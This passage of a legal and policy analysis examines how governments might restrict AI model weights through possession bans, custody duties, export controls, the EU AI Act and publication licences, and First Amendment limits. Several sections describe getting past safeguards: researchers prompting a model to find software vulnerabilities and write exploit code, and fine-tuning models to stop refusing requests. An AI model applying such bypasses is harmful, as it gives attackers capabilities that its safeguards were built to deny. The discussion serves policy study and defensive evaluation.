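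Hugging Face could compare uploads with a list of banned models in the same way. But the Internet Watch Foundation warns that the add-on files are small, easy to pass on privately and usable offline. Once someone has downloaded one, it may never pass through a company that checks files again.

Section 72 will therefore probably lead the police to few new suspects, and mostly add a charge against people they are already investigating for images. The extra charge is still useful when someone has a generator but has deleted the images it made. Hacking models have no comparable trade in outputs that would lead the police to people who possess a banned one. The police would mostly find such a model after an attack, when they could already charge the attacker with hacking.

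Prosecutors can also use existing law against people who make abuse images with lawful software. In October 2024 a court in Bolton jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years for offences that included making abuse images from photographs of real children. He had used Daz 3D, an ordinary commercial program for creating 3D figures. Prosecutors didn't need to show that the program was illegal, because they had the images and his messages.

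### The bill against Chinese models

An American proposal went much further than section 72. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors and politicians, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban importing AI technology from China or exporting it there. The bill would also have barred American companies from doing AI research with Chinese companies or investing in Chinese AI (*Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, 2025).

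404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* reported that under Hawley's bill, someone who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model could face up to 20 years in prison, a $1 million fine or both. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the bill "a broad attack on the very idea of scientific dialogue" with China and warned of ruinous penalties for researchers. Congress has not passed the bill.

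The bill was legally a transfer rule, but for anyone without a copy it would have worked much like a possession ban, because a person who downloads a file from abroad is both its importer and its new holder. It also selected models by country rather than by danger, so it would have covered a harmless Chinese translation model but not a more dangerous American one. A court would also have had to decide whether downloading a Chinese model from an American server that already has a copy counts as importing it.

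### Guarding weights that few people have

Custody duties avoid most of these problems because they apply to developers that the government can identify, before the weights reach the public. The best-known custody failure followed Meta's announcement of its LLaMA language models in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied, and about a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan as a BitTorrent download.

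Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest LLaMA model on laptops, and a Stanford team had trained it to follow instructions for less than $600. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but users kept sharing them. In June, Hawley and fellow senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta criticising how it had handled the release. In July, Meta published the next version's weights itself. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. Meta had vetted the recipients, but it had given identical copies to so many people that it couldn't control what each of them did.

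Other models have leaked besides LLaMA. In 2022 hackers stole the image model of the company NovelAI, and the file spread by BitTorrent. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. No leading developer has publicly confirmed the theft of its best closed model, but this is weak evidence of good security, because a developer may not notice the copying or may choose not to disclose it.

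Staff could steal weights. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026. He took designs and software rather than weights, but stealing weights in a similar way would break the same trade-secret laws. A custody duty puts more pressure on the employer to prevent such thefts.

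RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) is the usual reference for how much protection a developer needs. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building, and defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Attacker's approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
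| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in a standard operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

The RAND team advised developers to keep copies on as few systems as possible, give fewer people access and harden the software staff use to work with the weights. It thought developers would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5. These budgets can help a legislature decide which level to require. A law meant to stop criminals could aim for level 3, but one meant to keep weights from a major foreign power would have to require level 5, which the team thought nobody could yet achieve.

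No American state has written one of these levels into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. Violations can cost them up to $1 million.

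California makes developers keep their own security promises but doesn't decide how strong those promises have to be. Its reporting rule is also weaker than the 24-hour rule for stolen explosives, because a developer has to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. Early warning would be even more useful for weights than for explosives, because the thief can make further copies immediately.

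New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect the same month. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, it requires large developers to adopt safeguards that protect weights from theft, tampering and unauthorised access. A duty to adopt safeguards may be stronger than a duty to describe them, depending on whether anyone inspects the safeguards.

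Inspection could work much as it does for radioactive sources. Officials could review access logs, interview staff and hire testers to attempt a theft, as GAO did with its fictitious companies. But a developer could end a custody duty on unreleased weights by publishing them.

### What a ban could still achieve

A possession ban can be useful even if the police don't find every copy. Companies have assets to lose, auditors to satisfy and employees who may report them, so most would delete a banned model even if the police never searched for it. Cloud and hosting firms would also stop running it, which would make a very large model much less convenient to use.

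The case for a possession ban is stronger still for stolen weights that nobody has published. No member of the public has a lawful copy, so a ban would burden almost no harmless people. It would also avoid the problem that Canada and New York had with existing guns, which many owners never declared. If investigators learned that a gang had a frontier model's weights, they could seize them without first proving that it planned to attack anyone. The FBI lacked that power before 2001 when it found someone with ricin. Ordinary theft law may not cover a person who receives the file third-hand and had no part in the theft.

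Some proposals would restrict possession worldwide. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a single secure international laboratory that alone could develop the most advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Such a treaty would work like a possession rule with one licence holder. It would concentrate the risk of theft and a great deal of power in one place.

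A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI, would rely more on controlling hardware. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. But six B200 chips, enough to hold a one-terabyte model, have about as much computing power as 14 H100s, so someone could run a stolen copy without reaching the limit. The treaty would therefore be more effective at preventing the training of dangerous models than at stopping people from keeping existing ones.

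### Searching private computers

To enforce a ban against individuals, the police would have to search private computers, and they would rarely have grounds to search any particular one. A person with a banned model needn't buy anything unusual, meet a dealer or send the file to anyone. Even the electricity used to run a small model looks like that used to play video games.

Encryption makes the search harder. British police can already order a suspect to hand over a password, and refusal carries up to two years in prison, or five in cases of national security or child indecency. Someone facing a longer sentence for possessing the weights might refuse. American courts disagree about whether such orders violate the Fifth Amendment, which Haynes used against the gun register.

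A government could avoid the need for suspicion by scanning every computer, but even an accurate scanner could flag many innocent owners. Suppose 3,000 of a country's 30 million computers have a banned model, and a scanner finds every copy but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other machines. It would flag about 3,000 innocent owners along with the 3,000 guilty ones, and the police would have to search all 6,000 machines to tell them apart. Matching exact hashes would produce almost no false alarms, but users could defeat it by changing a single weight.

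Scanning on personal devices is already a realistic policy proposal. In September 2026 the British government announced plans to make Apple and Google block nude images on children's phones. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* that child safety groups supported the plan, but privacy experts warned about scanning on private devices. A scanner for weights would also have to run on adults' computers, including Linux machines whose owners can remove any program they like. The people most determined to keep a dangerous model could store it on one of those machines and disconnect the machine from the internet.

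## Can the release and export of model weights be licensed?

A licence to release or export weights applies while the developer has the only copies and officials know whom to supervise. A possession ban applies later and has to deal with copies that people already have.

In a July 2024 report on open models, NTIA advised the US government not to restrict them yet. It recommended gathering evidence on the risks and keeping the ability to act if those risks grew. Six months later, the Commerce Department introduced the first American control on weights, but it covered only closed models.

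### Category 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced the control a week before President Biden left office, as part of a larger rule on AI chips known as the diffusion rule. A new category on the export control list, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). BIS considered training compute a reasonable stand-in for a model's abilities, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

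A developer needed a licence to send such weights abroad, and BIS would normally refuse it. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) lists 18 exempt countries, including Britain, Japan and Germany. Companies based in those countries or the United States could also keep weights elsewhere, though not in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

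BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) set custody duties for a company that kept weights elsewhere. The company had to store them on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how much data could leave through each connection to those devices. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow channel such as an API. Extracting a one-terabyte file in six months requires about 63 kilobytes a second (10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds), far more than a single user receives when reading text answers.

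The rule did not restrict hosted access, and its guidelines for approved data centres abroad expressly allowed customers to use models through an API. The rule also exempted intentional publication, so a developer that needed a licence to send weights to a Brazilian company could publish them without one.

The government made the exemption because American export regulations generally don't cover published information and because it thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. Published models were also smaller. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold.

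BIS also accepted that guarding a closed model achieved little if the public could download a better one. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, 4E091 did not cover a model trained with less computing than the most advanced published model. The threshold would therefore have risen with each larger open release. But it would not have risen if an open developer had matched a controlled model's performance using less computing. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released a year later, was trained with about a seventeenth of 10²⁶ operations.

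Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the diffusion rule, but two days earlier the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected that the rule would have held back innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. These objections were to the whole rule and apply mostly to its limits on chips. Nobody knows how well 4E091 would have worked, because it never governed an export.

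### Two weeks in June 2026

Thirteen months later, the same administration imposed a much broader control on two models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards against misuse.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Their report reached the government, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. With immediate effect, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even a foreign employee working in its own offices. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both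 models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

BIS can send a private "is informed" letter telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a rule for comment. BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented.

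The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made Fable usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has not published evidence against it. If the result is right, the order kept very little from attackers, who could still use Kimi.

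More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld and Shepardson). On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos. Lutnick had considered the risk of diversion and found the safeguards adequate, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). Fable stayed offline until the government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and returned the next day.

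Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable but came back first, probably because Anthropic could name every organisation that would use it. The exemption worked much like a list of licensed buyers. Fable had far too many users to list, so Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more of the harmless requests for programming help. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

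### When does using a model count as an export?

Lutnick's first letter relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second power, in the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, such as China and Russia. But the letter covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds so widely.

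The bigger objection is that the customers never received the models. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's servers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies that sell online software relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June. The House of Representatives also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. Its supporters presumably thought BIS lacked that power, although legislatures sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

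Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguished three things the government might have been controlling. Weights fit export law best, because someone who receives them has the technology itself. But a control on weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the safeguards. The government might instead control dangerous answers, since the regulations cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled items. That could justify blocking instructions for a cyberattack, but it less clearly justifies blocking help with a spreadsheet. A control on all access is the broadest and has the weakest legal basis.

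The government could reply that access lets foreign companies copy a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers this with a comparison to ordinary software. When a company in the United States gives a foreigner a finished program but not its source code, the regulations don't treat this as an export of the source code, even though a skilled programmer can work out much of it from the program. Distillation also takes effort and recovers the original imperfectly. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the existing regulations, but it doesn't settle whether Congress should change them because of distillation.

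No court has decided the question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. BIS could therefore send a similar letter to another company. If it again withdrew the letter within three weeks, a court might not have time to rule.

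The directive turned a rule on transfer into a rule on access. As Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out, the weights of hosted models stay on American servers, and only their use crosses a border. A company shipping weights can check one recipient before it sends the file, but a company selling hosted access to hundreds of millions of people has to know who each of them is and keep checking as accounts change hands. This kind of order works only while the developer keeps the weights private.

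### Voluntary tests before release

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require licensing.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. A licence normally involves prior approval and a penalty for going ahead without it. Developers could see from the June directive that the government could impose such a penalty, since Lutnick's letter threatened Anthropic with prompt criminal and civil action if it did not comply. On 26 June, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for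 this, and called it a short-term step.

Developers can still refuse to take part, so the argument relies on pressure rather than legal duty. It is strong when applied to large developers, which have a lot to lose from a sudden shutdown, but much weaker for a university or small company that publishes an open model and may never have heard from the Commerce Department.

Under a proper licensing system, applicants would at least know what they have to prove. By mid-October, the government had not published the framework, and Conner could not tell which models it covered or whether companies could still share their models with other governments for testing. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were still withholding it. An applicant for an explosives permit can read the conditions and argue that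 an official has misapplied them, but developers have much less basis for challenging decisions made under an unpublished framework.

Anthropic has promised the government early access to its models and their safeguards, but it also wants Congress to write binding rules for all frontier developers. Just Security argued that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be able to act only through one-off private orders.

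### China's draft list

China may become the first country to license open releases, although its proposal is fairly mild. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft's scope is closer to that of 4E091 than to that of the American directive.

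Technology that is already public, through open-source releases or papers, would be exempt. Other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. A developer about to publish a new model can't rely on the exemption, because the weights aren't public yet, so the simplified licence would matter most at first release. Its effect will depend on how often officials refuse one, and the ministry has said that most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

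Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about three weeks after the draft appeared. Foreign governments have the least control over China's best open models, so a Chinese refusal to license their release could limit their spread far more than an American refusal. But Chinese officials would presumably refuse in China's own interests, which might include keeping a commercial lead as well as preventing misuse.

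### Europe's duties on the market

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires no licence. It puts duties on any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether by selling hosted access or offering the weights for download. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

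All developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless the model is open source. A model qualifies only if its developer publishes the weights and lets anyone use, change and share them freely. Meta's Llama licences restrict some uses, so they probably don't meet that test.

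The exemption does not apply if a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, which is useful because Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 falls below it.

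The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which gives it power over hosted access but not over copies of published weights. So for an open model, Europe's main safeguard is the developer's testing before release, backed by the threat of a fine if the developer does it badly.

| Measure | Sending weights to a foreign customer | Giving foreigners hosted access | Publishing weights |
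|---|---|---|---|
| US category 4E091 (never enforced) | Licence, with exemptions for allies | Free | Free |
| US directive of June 2026 (two models, withdrawn) | Licence | Licence | Unclear |
| China's draft list | Licence for restricted models | Free | Simplified licence for new releases |
| EU AI Act | Duties if the customer is in the EU | Duties if the customer is in the EU | Duties, lighter for most open-source models |

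### What would a publication licence have to test?

A country could go further and forbid publishing the weights of a frontier model without a licence. In the United States, courts would first have to decide whether free speech law allows such a rule. The practical problems begin with choosing who must apply.

A threshold based on training compute is easy to check, but it becomes outdated quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls sixfold a year. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. A fixed threshold would miss equally capable models within a year. Lowering it by the same factor each year would eventually cover models trained by universities and small firms.

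The law would also have to deal with people who alter a published model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model generally becomes responsible for it as a new developer only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. That spares thousands of hobbyists from paperwork. But removing a model's safeguards against harmful requests takes far less computing, so a licensing law with the same threshold would not require a licence from someone who did this.

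For the same reason, officials would have to test a model with its safeguards removed. They could fine-tune it to stop refusing requests, give it the tools an attacker would use, and measure how well it carries out a simulated network attack or answers questions about making a pathogen. They would then compare it with models already public, because only the additional ability is a reason to refuse a licence.

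Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for bypasses of hosted models' safeguards that includes a similar comparison. Bypasses are rated on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. Officials could use the first two criteria to decide whether to license the publication of weights. The last two matter less because someone who has the weights can retrain the model and doesn't need a clever prompt.

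### What does a refusal achieve?

If Amazon had needed a licence to publish Ergo on 1 December 2026, a refusal would have denied attackers very little, because anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was closer than Ergo to the best closed models. A refusal would also have given American companies that wanted an open model more reason to choose the Chinese model.

Refusing a license would achieve more if the model were well ahead of every public model. At the recent pace, defenders would have about four months before an open model caught up. The delay would be more useful against hacking than against help with pathogens, but it would postpone some harm in both cases.

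But the developers with such models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, already keep their best weights private. An American publication licence would therefore mostly affect companies whose models are no better than foreign ones. It might still be worth having in case a leading developer changes its mind. If none does, the scheme would receive few applications and cost little to run, like the EU's licences for bomb ingredients.

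The result would be different if the main countries refused licences for the same models. Most developers that publish very large models are based in the United States, China and France, so only a few governments would need to agree on a shared test. American diplomats secured similar cooperation from the governments of countries where factories made methaqualone powder. Those governments had little reason to protect the trade, but China gains customers and influence from its open models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

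### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can release model weights in stages instead of deciding once whether to publish them or keep them private. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to write fake news. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

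In August of that year, two graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI's nine-month delay therefore kept a model of that kind from the public for only about six months. It did give OpenAI and outside researchers time to study how well people and software could detect the model's writing.

A modern version could first give access to government testers and selected defenders, then offer hosted access to the public, then give the weights to vetted organisations, and finally publish them. Every step except publication can be reversed, as long as the vetted organisations keep the weights secure. The first step proved useful when selected defenders got early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

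A law could require a minimum period of hosted access before publication. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for about two weeks before it published the weights, and the model's lag at publication was 64 days. A 90-day minimum would have delayed the weights until late January 2027 and increased the lag to about 140 days, assuming nobody else published an equal model first. Hospitals and firms that need a local copy would also have had to wait.

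Hosted access also reveals only some of the danger. The developer can see what people try to do and how often its filters stop them, but not what they could do without the filters. Three months without incident on an API therefore don't prove that the weights are safe to publish. Staged release works best together with tests of the unprotected model, and it gives officials time to do those tests properly.

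### Arbitrary decisions and favoured competitors

Many critics of the June directive accepted that a government might need to stop a release, but objected to how the directive did so. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supported a power to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law. It also warned that if a narrow bypass of a model's safeguards were enough to force its withdrawal, no developer could release a new model, because all known safeguards can be bypassed in this way.

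Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the directive as proof that the blacklisting had been right. The government also reportedly had no plans to impose the same control on other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. None of this proves retaliation, and the limits on OpenAI's release later that month are some evidence against it. But the first letter set out no test that Anthropic had failed, so outsiders could not check whether the government was treating it like other companies.

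Competition makes the problem worse. Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, but it also makes its own models. Rivals often have the skill to find a dangerous flaw, so officials can't ignore their reports, but they need to repeat the test themselves before acting. Closed developers would also benefit from a licence that kept free competitors off the market, which is a reason to be cautious when they recommend one. On 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) raised questions about the directive's effect on American competitiveness.

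Rozenshtein wants Congress to set real standards and a defined process. Published tests, written reasons and a right of appeal would make it harder for officials to favour one company. Officials would still have a lot of discretion, as national officials did over the EU's licences for bomb ingredients.

Congress would also have to decide what happens if officials miss their deadline. Under the Brady Act, a gun sale can generally go ahead if the FBI is late, as happened before the Charleston murders. The same default for model weights could let a developer publish a dangerous model because an office was short of staff, and nobody could get the copies back. If a missed deadline meant refusal, officials could block a company indefinitely without giving a reason. A compromise would allow hosted access after the deadline, require officials to decide before the weights could be published, and let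 the developer ask a court to order that decision.

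## Does free speech law allow the state to license the publication of weights?

Anyone who wants to sell dynamite in the United States needs a licence, and a court will uphold that requirement if it is rationally connected to a legitimate aim such as safety. If officials refuse the licence, the seller can't sell until an appeal succeeds. Requiring a licence to publish is much harder to defend, because the First Amendment to the Constitution protects freedom of speech. Lawyers call such a requirement a prior restraint, an official rule or order that stops people from publishing something before a court has found it unlawful.

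In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court set aside an order that had shut down a scandal-mongering newspaper, but accepted that the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 it refused, by six votes to three, to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), lawyers usually take from that case the test that the government must show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat.

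American courts prefer to punish unlawful speech after publication, when a jury can judge what the defendant actually published. That works badly for weights, because convicting a developer doesn't retrieve the copies that others have already downloaded.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had used public sources, interviews and factory visits. But the Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear weapon designs as secret no matter who works them out, and lets the government ask a court to stop their disclosure.

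A trial judge, Robert Warren, granted a temporary ban in March. He doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article alone, but thought it might help a country that already had the expertise. He also thought that nobody could undo the harm if he wrongly allowed publication. In September, before the appeal court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.

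*United States v. Progressive* is the best American precedent for restraining technical information, but it is only one trial judge's preliminary ruling. The ban kept one magazine from publishing for about six months and ended when someone else published. Similarly, early control of Claude Mythos Preview mattered less once anyone could download GLM-5.3.

### Encryption code

In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software much like a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to license either the program or his paper about it (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

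In May 1999 an appeals panel ruled for Bernstein by two to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code, which people write and read, to explain ideas to each other. It expressed no opinion on object code, the machine instructions that a computer produces from source code. It held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because officials had no clear criteria and, in some cases, no firm deadline, and because courts could not review their refusals. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did.

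The law professor Peter Junger wanted to post encryption code on his website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but required a licence for the electronic version. In April 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score. Because code also makes computers do things, the court chose a less demanding test than the one for ordinary speech. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed that test.

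By then the Commerce Department had changed its rules. Since January 2000 it had let people publish encryption source code online without a licence if they sent officials a copy or its web address. The lawsuits were one reason for the change, but American software companies were also losing sales to foreign rivals, and strong encryption was already available abroad. Supporters of PGP, an email encryption program, had exported its source code as printed books and scanned them in Europe. Nobody could do that with a frontier model, because a trillion weights, printed 2,000 to a page, would fill 500,000 books of 1,000 pages each.

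A publisher of code can lose a free speech challenge even if the court treats code as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld a ban on posting it because the law targeted what the program did. Copies of the program remained easy to find despite the ban.

### Files for printing guns

In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a plastic single-shot pistol. The State Department made the company remove the files within days, but people had reportedly downloaded them about 100,000 times by then. In 2016 an appeals court declined to suspend the federal restriction. Two years later the government settled and agreed to let the company publish, but several states won a court order blocking that part of the deal.

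Since 2021, Commerce Department rules have in effect required a licence to post gun files online in a form ready for a 3D printer. The department usually exempts published information from licensing, and it kept that exemption for model weights in category 4E091. Congress or the department could require a licence to publish weights too, but that requirement would face the same constitutional questions as the gun file rule.

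New Jersey went further in 2018 by making it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed or registered gun manufacturer, even if the sender is elsewhere. Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website and turns away New Jersey residents without a federal licence, but other people still share gun files online.

On 12 February 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the company's challenge. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that the First Amendment can cover code but not "purely functional code" with no expressive use. Courts must look at the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what, if anything, the code communicates. Krause rejected Junger's comparison with a musical score, because a score can't carry out a task by itself.

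The court didn't decide whether gun files are speech, because Defense Distributed had listed types of file without explaining what they communicate and had turned down a chance to add that explanation. The judges refused in April to rehear the case, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". In September the Court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October. A single justice can prompt such a request, as Edwards (2026) notes in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, so it is weak evidence of who would win.

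### Are weights speech?

Weights have a weak claim to be speech under most of Krause's questions. Rozenshtein compares the source code of a toy model with its weights. A programmer can quickly understand the code, but even an expert can't read the weights, which mainly control what a machine does. People can learn from studying weights, but Rozenshtein, borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, points out that taking a padlock apart is also the best way to learn how it works, and nobody thinks that handing over a padlock is speech.

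In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024), Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add that no human writes the weights either. Trevino and Nikolich's *Securing the Weights* (2026) likewise treats spreading them as conduct.

The lawyer Michel Paradis takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He starts with the developer's choice of training text. Courts protect editors who select other people's speech, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court applied this principle to social media feeds. Paradis argues that a language model is also a selection of speech and that it expresses a point of view. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. On this view, weights can hold speech even though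 people can't read them directly, as the pits on a compact disc do.

The comparison with a disc is weaker than it looks, because a disc plays the song its maker chose, while a model produces answers its developer has never seen. Paradis concedes that weights are much further removed from the original text, but finds no existing legal rule that makes this matter. The argument about viewpoint would be strong against a law that banned models for their politics, and Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. The argument is less persuasive against a law that applies to models based only on whether they can break into a network.

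Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train and run a model, but not its weights, because engineers write, read and discuss the algorithms. Paradis would give the weights more protection than the algorithms, arguing that algorithms are instructions while weights represent speech. Because these experts disagree, a legislature can't safely assume that courts will protect weights or that they won't.

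Users may have rights too. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information from any source, which would cover a model's answers. Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, but replies that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That reply is weaker now that the June 2026 directive has shown how quickly the government can cut off hosted access.

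The classification matters because it determines what the government has to prove.

| How a court might treat publishing weights | What the government must show | Likely result for a publication licence |
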